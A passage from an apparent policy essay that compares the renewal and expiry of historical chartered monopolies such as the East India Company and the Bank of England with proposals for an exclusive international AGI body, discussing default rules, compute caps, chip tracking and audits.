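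However, a government could keep the service and still end the monopoly. In 1813 and again in 1833, Parliament opened the company's trade to competitors but left the company in charge of India.

The two Banks of the United States do not fit the pattern at all. The Treasury depended on both but did not decide whether to renew their charters. The Hudson's Bay licence is another exception. A Commons committee thought exclusive trade kept order in the north-west, but the licence expired anyway and Parliament had to provide magistrates afterwards.

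The privilege also helped create the dependence. Broz and Grossman quote Walter Bagehot, who wrote in 1873 that Britain's reliance on one reserve of gold came from "an accumulation of legal privileges on a single bank". Parliament had kept other banks small for more than a century, so it had no replacement for the Bank of England by the time it might have wanted one.

### Allies in government

The East India Company lost its trade in 1698 after its Tory allies lost power, and the First Bank of the United States lost its charter after the Federalists lost power. Allies could also protect a company. In 1783 Charles James Fox, a leading minister, proposed a bill to give the government more control over the East India Company. The company's directors and shareholders joined the king to defeat it in the House of Lords, which helped bring down the government.

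Bogart uses a theory by Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast to interpret the company's history. They argue that rulers restrict entry to markets so that privileged groups profit from the regime and have a reason to support it. If so, a privilege should be most at risk when the ruling group changes. The English company's troubles in 1660 and the 1690s fit this well, as do the Dutch company's nationalisation in 1795 and Jackson's attack on the Second Bank.

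Political allies do not explain the outcome in other cases. The English East India Company won its longest extension in 1730, when its ties to the governing Whigs were at their weakest. It lost its monopoly on the India trade in 1813 even though its supporters held about 13% of the seats in the Commons, compared with 12% in 1790. Fewer of them sat on the government's side after the 1812 election, but ministers had decided to open the trade before it. In 1811 the president and the Treasury secretary both wanted to keep the First Bank, and in 1832 majorities in both houses voted to keep the Second. Neither charter was renewed, because allies were of little use unless they controlled every stage at which a renewal could fail.

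### Organised rivals

Organised opposition from outsiders is the best single predictor that a holder would lose its privileges. Outsiders had campaigned before the East India Company's losses in 1698, 1813 and 1833, the African company's loss in 1712, and the losses of both American banks. Canada's politicians played a similar role against the Hudson's Bay Company, though they wanted land more than furs. In every case where the table records no organised opponents, the holder won renewal.

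The main exception is 1730, when merchants from three ports offered to refinance the government's debt and still lost. The Dutch company also survived a strong campaign in 1622, but its opponents were shareholders who wanted more control over the company and did not want to compete with it.

A monopoly's opponents often wanted different things. According to the historian Henry Horwitz, some critics of the English East India Company disliked sending any silver to Asia, some wanted a regulated company, and others had fallen out with Josiah Child.

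A company could sometimes buy out a small group of rivals. The English East India Company merged with the Whig syndicate's company, and the Hudson's Bay Company merged with its main competitor in 1821. Pettigrew and Van Cleve point out that once the East India Company's opponents could invest in it, they wanted strong enforcement too. The African company could not do this because its opponents were spread across dozens of English towns and American colonies.

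The pattern probably makes rivals look more powerful than they were. People are more likely to fund a campaign when they think the government is ready to listen, as the provincial towns did in 1812. Historians also have more reason to record a campaign that succeeded.

### A working substitute

In both the India and Africa trades, Parliament could see who would carry on the trade if the monopoly ended. Private merchants were already carrying Indian goods to Europe before Parliament opened the India trade. Between 1698 and 1709, separate traders carried about four-fifths of the captives that English ships took from Africa.

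The Bank of England and the East India Company both benefited when alternatives to them failed. The Land Bank never opened, and the Bank of England won its first protection against competitors the following year. Pettigrew and Van Cleve argue that the collapse of the South Sea Company, which had offered another way to support the state's finances, showed how firmly the East India Company had established itself.

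People were also sometimes wrong about whether a substitute could do a chartered company's work. In 1811 many members of Congress thought that state banks could replace the First Bank, but five years later Congress chartered another national bank to help restore order to the currency. After 1834 private merchants could bring tea from China but could not take over the East India Company's dealings with Chinese officials.

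The merchants of 1730 are again an exception, since they had a plan and the money to carry it out. The Hudson's Bay licence is the opposite exception, since it expired although nobody else had the posts, boats and credit to run the northern fur trade.

### The holder's performance

Both American banks failed to win renewal despite performing well, while companies that performed poorly often survived. In 1773 the British government rescued the East India Company with a loan of £1.4 million and gave it extra privileges in the American tea trade. The company repaid the loan in 1777 and won another extension in 1781. The Dutch company's Asian business lost money every year in the eighteenth century, but the States General kept renewing its charter.

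Performance mattered more when a company became too poor to bargain. This fits the Dutch company in 1795, the African company in 1712 and, to some extent, the English East India Company in 1813. Performance also mattered for the Federal Reserve Banks, whose popularity made a permanent charter easier to pass, and for the tea monopoly, whose high prices gave its critics their best evidence.

In the autumn of 1708, a few weeks after settling the terms of the East India merger, Lord Godolphin wrote that "a pack of knaves" had managed the Royal African Company for years. His low opinion may help explain why ministers did so little for the company, but even under honest managers it would have had to pay for the forts.

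### What happened if nobody acted

A long term did little by itself to protect a monopoly. The Royal African Company's monopoly was meant to last a thousand years, and the Royal Navy protected it along the sea route, according to the University of Warwick's *How England’s political revolution empowered African leaders in the slave trade* (2025), but Parliament opened the trade after twenty-six years.

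The rule for what happened without a new agreement mattered more. Inaction ended the African company's duty in 1712, the First Bank's charter in 1811 and the Hudson's Bay licence in 1859. The Bank of England could continue until the government gave notice, and after 1927 the Federal Reserve Banks could continue until Congress passed a law to end them. Neither the Bank of England nor the Reserve Banks ever lost a charter through political deadlock.

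This comparison is not entirely fair, because a charter holder in a strong position could also negotiate better drafting. A deadline also has little force if the government does not want to enforce it. If the States General settled the Dutch company's second renewal only in 1647, the company must have traded for several years without a final agreement.

### How many bodies could block a renewal

A charter should be harder to renew when several bodies must agree, and the American cases support this. The House and Senate each stopped the First Bank's renewal by the narrowest possible margin, and the president alone stopped the Second Bank's. In Britain, a government with a majority in the Commons could usually pass whatever it had agreed with the company.

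In the Dutch Republic, the company had to satisfy many more bodies, but it always got its renewal, by giving them places on its boards. In exchange for renewal in the 1640s, it gave seats to Haarlem and Leiden. *Inventaris van het archief van de Verenigde Oost-Indische Compagnie (VOC), 1602-1795 (1811)* (Meilink-Roelofsz, Raben and Spijkerman, 1992) shows that it also gave Dordrecht an additional seat in a southern chamber and Alkmaar one that alternated between Hoorn and Enkhuizen. The provinces of Overijssel and Groningen each gained an extraordinary director.

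These towns and provinces wanted a share in a company they expected to continue. Many of the American banks' opponents wanted the banks abolished, so a seat on the board would not have satisfied them. The number of bodies that could block a renewal therefore mattered less when the charter holder had something those bodies wanted.

### Early renewal and renewal at the deadline

Of the 29 decisions, 26 were ordinary attempts at renewal. The other three were the loss to a rival in 1698, the nationalisation of 1795 and the purchase of Rupert's Land.

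| When the decision came | Renewed in full | Narrowed | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three years early | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Three years or less before the deadline | 9 | 3 | 4 |

Early applications did much better, but applying early may not have been the reason. Nobody has to decide early, so early renewals mostly happened when both sides already wanted a deal. A deadline forces a decision even when one side doesn't want a deal. The only early application that failed was the Second Bank's, which was made without the president's agreement.

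A government that renewed early also gave up the chance to learn more before committing itself. In 1838 the Crown reduced this disadvantage by reserving the power to create colonies within the Hudson's Bay Company's licensed territory, and it later used that power.

### Ending a privilege in stages

Parliament removed the East India Company's privileges in stages over several decades. Each stage showed whether private merchants could do the work, and gave some of them a reason to ask for more. Removing the privileges gradually also let ministers keep the parts of the company they still needed. Congress instead let each national bank's federal powers end on a single day, and regretted the first of these decisions within five years.

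However, gradual change was expensive for consumers. The lowest estimate given to the Commons committee in 1830 was that the China monopoly cost British tea drinkers £0.98 million a year. If that rate held throughout, keeping the monopoly from 1814 to 1834 cost them almost £20 million.

A partial opening could also ruin the holder, as it did the Royal African Company after 1698.

### The cost of ending a charter

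Bogart's revenue figures show how much easier it became for the government to repay the East India Company, as it had to before ending the monopoly:

| Date | Debt to repay | Government revenue | Debt as share of one year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1710 | £3.2 million | £5.2 million | 61% |
| 1730 | £3.2 million | £6.2 million | 52% |
| 1780 | £4.2 million | £12.9 million | 33% |
| 1810–11 | £1.2 million | £66.8 million | 2% |

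The 1780 figure assumes that the 1744 loan carried the same condition as the earlier ones. Part of the later fall came from wartime taxes and higher prices, but the debt had also shrunk. By 1811 repayment was no longer a serious obstacle.

The African duty, the First Bank's charter and the Hudson's Bay licence could end without any repayment, and all three lapsed. The low cost made ending a grant easier but did not guarantee it. In 1927 Congress made the Federal Reserve Banks' charters permanent, even though ending them would have required no such repayment to shareholders.

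Compensation was also easier to agree when the British government did not have to pay it. Indian taxpayers funded the East India Company's dividend after 1834, and Canada paid for Rupert's Land. To end the Bank of England's privileges in 1855, the Treasury would have had to pay the compensation itself, and it left them in place.

### Few cases, and mostly survivors

The East India Company and the Bank of England account for 18 of the 29 decisions, so the table contains much less independent evidence than 29 separate decisions would. The cases also influenced one another. Pettigrew and Van Cleve found that some of the same merchants attacked the East India and African monopolies at the same time, and that Sir Benjamin Bathurst, who negotiated for the East India Company, was also a leading official of the African company. Lord North bargained with the East India Company and the Bank of England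 during the same war, and a single Parliament settled both their charters in 1833. Hamilton copied the Bank of England when he designed his bank, and Congress later gave the Federal Reserve Banks the same twenty-year term as Hamilton's bank.

The selection favours famous, long-lived companies. The table includes only one of the twenty-eight English trading companies chartered between 1555 and 1640, the East India Company. If eight companies each have an even chance of surviving each renewal, then on average four survive the first, two survive the second and one survives the third. The last company's history would show three renewals in a row, which would make renewal look almost automatic.

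This comparison probably understates the effect of performance, because a badly run company could fail long before its first renewal and never be included. The same bias makes governments look more willing to renew charters than they were.

Motives are the hardest part to establish. Members of Congress who spoke about the Constitution in 1811 may have cared more about their local banks, and petitioners who praised free trade often wanted protection for their own goods. Records of private negotiations would be better evidence, but Broz and Grossman found none that survive from the talks before the Bank of England's renewals. The payments in the table are minimums, because nobody had a reason to record a bribe. We know of the East India Company's alleged bribes of the 1690s only because the Commons investigated.

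## What the cases imply for an exclusive AGI charter

Most people who have proposed an exclusive AGI body explain in detail how its monopoly would start, but not how it would end. The older charters suggest this is a serious gap. They are a weaker guide to how long an AGI monopoly should last, because that monopoly would have a different purpose and its mistakes might be permanent.

### The proposals and their missing terms

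*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the clearest plan for an exclusive AGI charter. A treaty would create one secure facility, MAGIC, and make it illegal to develop advanced AI anywhere else. Everyone else would have to keep each training run (the computation that builds a model from data) below 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the cap on their customers, and export controls would keep advanced chips from states that refused to join. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones, and would stop building if it could not prove them safe. Member states would support it and share the benefits.

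Hausenloy and colleagues set no term, option date or rule for renewal. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) adds that member states should meet at least once a year and could discuss changing the cap. But MAGIC itself would set and update the cap, so it would decide the extent of its own monopoly.

If MAGIC's treaty had no termination clause, it could normally end only if every party agreed, under the general law of treaties quoted in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). A member could not withdraw either, unless the parties had meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied it. On paper, MAGIC would therefore have a term close to the thousand years granted to the Royal African Company.

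Later plans differ in whether they provide for an ending. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would pool their largest training runs. Its five phases run from agreeing on a pilot to making agreements with adversaries. No phase ends the project, though dissatisfied allies could withdraw. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) comes closest to the fixed terms of the old charters. It proposes an interim arrangement that members would have to renegotiate after a certain number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.

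*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed without catastrophic risks, rather than until a fixed date. According to Finke, one of the requirements for ending the halt is a globally monitored AI project. If everyone outside that project stayed under the old limits, as Finke assumes, an exclusive AGI charter would begin when the halt ended.

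### Finke's rules for ending an agreement

Finke offers the most detailed exit plan, for an agreement between the NATO states and China to cap computing power. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey set conditions for ending the whole agreement, and most only let a state withdraw. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was more like an old charter. It guaranteed a minimum term of about fourteen years, after which any signatory could end it on two years' notice, and Japan eventually did.

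Finke recommends a first period of five years, during which the members would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw earlier, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because no one has built a frontier data centre faster than that, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started one. The East India Company, by contrast, had three years' notice.

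Finke doubts that a fixed period would work well on its own. Developers who expected the cap to expire could spend the last years preparing to expand, and the members might have to restrict those preparations too. Companies could also concentrate their lobbying around the expiry date. The campaigns against the East India Company support this concern, since merchants in many towns organised around the same expiry date. People who wanted a stricter cap could use the deadline as well, but they would probably have less money.

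### Members that come to depend on the body

The Bank of England became hard to replace because Parliament had restricted its competitors. An exclusive AGI charter could create the same problem much faster, because it would ban every possible replacement from the first day. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to produce scientific discoveries first and, if it can make them safe, general-purpose systems that could do a large share of paid work. Once the economy relied on those systems, a government that ended the monopoly would put that economy at risk.

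It would also have to ask MAGIC whether opening the field was safe, because nobody else would have worked with such systems. In 1857 a Commons committee could check the Hudson's Bay Company's evidence against a travel book by the company's governor. Members of an AGI treaty might have no comparable source to check MAGIC's answer against. Companies already know much more about their strongest systems than outsiders do. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that the charts Anthropic published in December 2026 included three models it had not released.

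Forethought considers an extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI gains such an advantage that it becomes a de facto world government. A renewal date would then be useless, because the grantors could no longer refuse to renew the charter. Forethought is unsure how likely this is. AI progress would have to be very fast, continue for a long time and stay inside one project.

However, dependence on a service does not have to protect a monopoly. Parliament opened the India and China trades while leaving the East India Company in charge of India. MAGIC's early discoveries would also be information, which members could easily keep if the body closed. Dependence would therefore be a small danger during the research stage and a much greater one once members relied on systems that only MAGIC could run.

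### What the body would keep

Just as the Hudson's Bay Company kept its posts and boats when its licence expired, MAGIC would keep its chips, trained models and staff. Hausenloy and colleagues would require staff to sign non-compete clauses barring them from similar projects after they leave. These clauses would help contain dangerous knowledge during the monopoly. But if they outlasted it, new developers could not hire the only people with experience, and the monopoly would continue in practice.

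MAGIC would have no shareholders to buy out, so the treaty could decide who received its property. Governments could take over a model, as Adam Smith wanted them to take over a company's forts, and could give every member a copy. But each copy would make theft more likely. It would be hard to verify that a model had been deleted, and the staff would still remember how they had built it.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, avoids an exclusive holder. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that everybody could see anything one researcher could see, including the code for training a model. No company would control knowledge that the others needed, but anyone who secretly broke the rules would have that knowledge too.

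### Interlopers and untraced chips

An exclusive AGI charter would be easier to enforce than the trading companies' charters in one respect. The East India Company had to police whole oceans, whereas Belfield notes that many steps in the production of AI chips have only one to three suppliers.

Some chips would still escape. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. Whether the other 1.5% matter depends on how many an interloper needs. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what one of Nvidia's H100 chips manages in training. To reach MAGIC's cap in 100 days, an interloper would need:

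10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 290 chips

A model that took 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 chips for the same time, which would be much harder to hide.

Member governments could also undermine the monopoly themselves. James I licensed rivals to a company whose monopoly he was supposed to protect, and a member of an AGI treaty might secretly let a domestic laboratory exceed the cap. Finke assumes that damage to a state's reputation would be the main deterrent. Unlike James's subjects, other treaty members could inspect and retaliate, but they would first have to find the laboratory.

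Interlopers in the older trades also usefully showed Parliament that private merchants could do the monopolist's work. An AGI treaty could not safely allow the same test, because a successful interloper might cause the disaster that the monopoly was meant to prevent.

### How a cap on computing power could erode

The Bank of England's monopoly covered only banks that issued notes, and deposit banking took more than a century to bypass it. An AGI monopoly defined by computing power could erode within a few years.

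In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the recent growth in AI capabilities has come from better algorithms. Kaplan adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

That could still be up to a hundred times MAGIC's cap. But suppose that better algorithms divide the operations needed for a given capability by *g* every year. Developers outside MAGIC could then match a 10²⁶ model without breaking the cap after:

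years = log(10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ log *g*

If *g* is 3, this takes 4.2 years. If it is 10, it takes two.

Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw this problem and proposed lowering the cap as algorithms improve. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ operations in five years to keep restricting the same capability. Under the earlier assumption, a single chip could perform that many operations in about four months, so inspectors would have to monitor individual chips instead of data centres.

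These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the cap could slow the improvement in algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that developers need large training runs to discover some improvements and many chips to test others. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Readers disagree about what Kaplan's figures mean for treaties. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called them "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figures covered most of the year's models, so the strongest might have used more computing power. If dangerous capabilities still take very large training runs, a cap could work for some time.

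A treaty could define the monopoly differently. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests restricting how much computing power companies use to improve AI, whatever the size of each run. Companies would then have a reason to relabel their work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless research than miss research that speeds up progress.

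Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies use it to set common limits. A limit on loss would account for better algorithms but miss improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

### What members would get for a renewal

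George Savile and Andrew Jackson complained that their governments were selling bank charters too cheaply. MAGIC would pay its members no bonus, but the members could still renew its charter without demanding enough in return. They would want evidence of safety, access to its records and a fair share of the benefits. Once the charter was renewed, MAGIC's managers would have much the same reason to delay an inspection as the Dutch company's directors had to obstruct their audit.

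Jackson's remedy, an auction, would be dangerous here because the winner might be whichever developer promised the most benefits soonest, and that developer might be the least careful. But without any competitor, members could not easily tell whether MAGIC was slow because it was cautious or because it was badly run. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Members could then compare the laboratories with one another, though secrets would be harder to keep.

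### Renewal in a crisis

William Pitt renewed the Bank of England's charter twelve years early to get a wartime loan. Members of an AGI treaty might make a similar bargain with MAGIC if they feared that a state outside the treaty was about to overtake them. MAGIC would then be in its strongest position, and its members would have the least time to question it.

But refusing to renew could be worse. The lapse of the First Bank left the United States without a national bank in wartime, and the lapse of an AGI monopoly during a crisis might start a race. Finke's two-year extension is a sensible compromise because it would get the members through an emergency without committing them for decades.

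### Many grantors and permanent mistakes

One parliament or king granted most of the older charters. Finke's agreement would have 33 members, counting China and NATO's present 32 states. Suppose that each has a 98% chance of wanting an extension, that they decide independently, and that all of them must agree. The chance of an extension is:

0.98³³ ≈ 51%

A treaty that could end only by unanimous consent would protect the monopoly in the same way. Even if each member had a 98% chance of wanting to end the treaty, it would survive about half the time. Real governments influence one another, so these figures overstate the difficulty. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could decide instead. With five members, the chance of ending the treaty would rise to 90%.

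The closest precedent is the Dutch company, which won over provinces and cities by giving them seats on its boards. MAGIC could similarly offer its members jobs, contracts or early access to its discoveries. This might secure a renewal of its charter without making anybody safer.

A charter's safety purpose also changes what counts as success. Campaigners treated the growth of the slave trade as proof that open trade worked, although the people it enslaved had no say. Faster development after an AGI monopoly ended would likewise not show that ending it was right.

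Smith's case for a temporary monopoly also fits AGI poorly. He defended such a monopoly as a reward for past risks, which can end on a fixed date. The reason for an AGI monopoly would be a continuing danger, which might pass before that date or long after it.

Governments could correct many of their mistakes, as Congress did when it chartered a second national bank. But if an AGI monopoly ended too soon, somebody might release a system that nobody could recall. If it lasted too long, the holder might become too powerful to remove. A rule that ended the monopoly automatically would guard against the second danger but increase the first.

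### Can states master the companies they create?

The historian William Dalrymple draws a more hopeful lesson from the East India Company. *Come smantellare la più grande azienda del mondo* (2026), the Italian version of his New York Times essay, compares the company with today's largest technology firms. He accepts that these firms have no standing armies or territory, but argues that they work ever more closely with the armed forces and spend heavily on politics, as the company did. According to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, he concludes that "states can master corporations" and that today's governments have the means to do so but lack the nerve.

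But Britain took over the company's government of India only after the rebellion of 1857. Dalrymple himself says that Britain needed decades to bring the company under control, and his account of its rescue in 1773 shows why. *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus* (Joe is Wypoxic, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dalrymple writes that Parliament could not let the company fail, because its stock supported the government's credit and about 40% of the members of the Commons owned some.

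The reply is right about the company's government of India but wrong about its trade. Parliament ended the company's two trading monopolies in 1814 and 1834 without a catastrophe, on dates known about twenty years in advance. The company's rule in India had no end date after 1853, and ended after a disaster. This contrast is only weak evidence for fixed dates, because Parliament had renewed the company's rule at three earlier deadlines.

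Dalrymple's argument is also easier to apply to a company than to MAGIC. Parliament had full legal authority over the East India Company, but no single legislature would have that authority over an international body. Belfield's project would come closer to answering to one legislature, because the United States would probably make the final decisions, but its allies would then have little control. Governments might also be unable to act after a catastrophe involving AI, whereas Britain could still act after the rebellion.

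### Which design choices the cases support

The cases most strongly support deciding in advance what happens if nobody acts, since that default rule ended some of the older grants and kept others going. An AGI treaty would need separate default rules for the body, its exclusive right and the cap on everybody else. For example, if the members failed to agree on a renewal, MAGIC might have to stop training more capable models while the cap stayed in place. Neither MAGIC nor its rivals would then profit from deadlock, whereas the separate slave traders did in 1712. But no earlier charter worked this way, and a deadlock could hold up useful research for years.

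The evidence for requiring an independent audit before every renewal is fairly strong. Only the Dutch case shows directly what can happen without one, but the directors had ordinary incentives that MAGIC's managers would share. Those incentives are also a reason not to let MAGIC set the cap that defines its monopoly.

The historical cases moderately support keeping a substitute ready. Parliament found it easier to open the India and Africa trades because other merchants were already trading there. For AI, the substitute could be a second laboratory or a group of outside experts with full access to MAGIC's models. Either would increase the risk of theft, and the older cases do not show how much of that risk to accept.

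It would also be wise to settle, before the body exists, who gets the models and chips and when staff may work elsewhere. The East India and Hudson's Bay companies both won generous terms by bargaining over property they already held. Two cases are limited evidence, but this precaution would have little downside.

The cases give almost no guidance on how long the term should be. Twenty-year and twenty-one-year grants were sometimes renewed and sometimes lapsed, and either length would be far too long if a cap on computing power can become ineffective in about four years. Finke's five-year term is a judgment about AI, with little support from history. The older monopolies do suggest that the first review should come before the members start to rely on the body's general-purpose systems.
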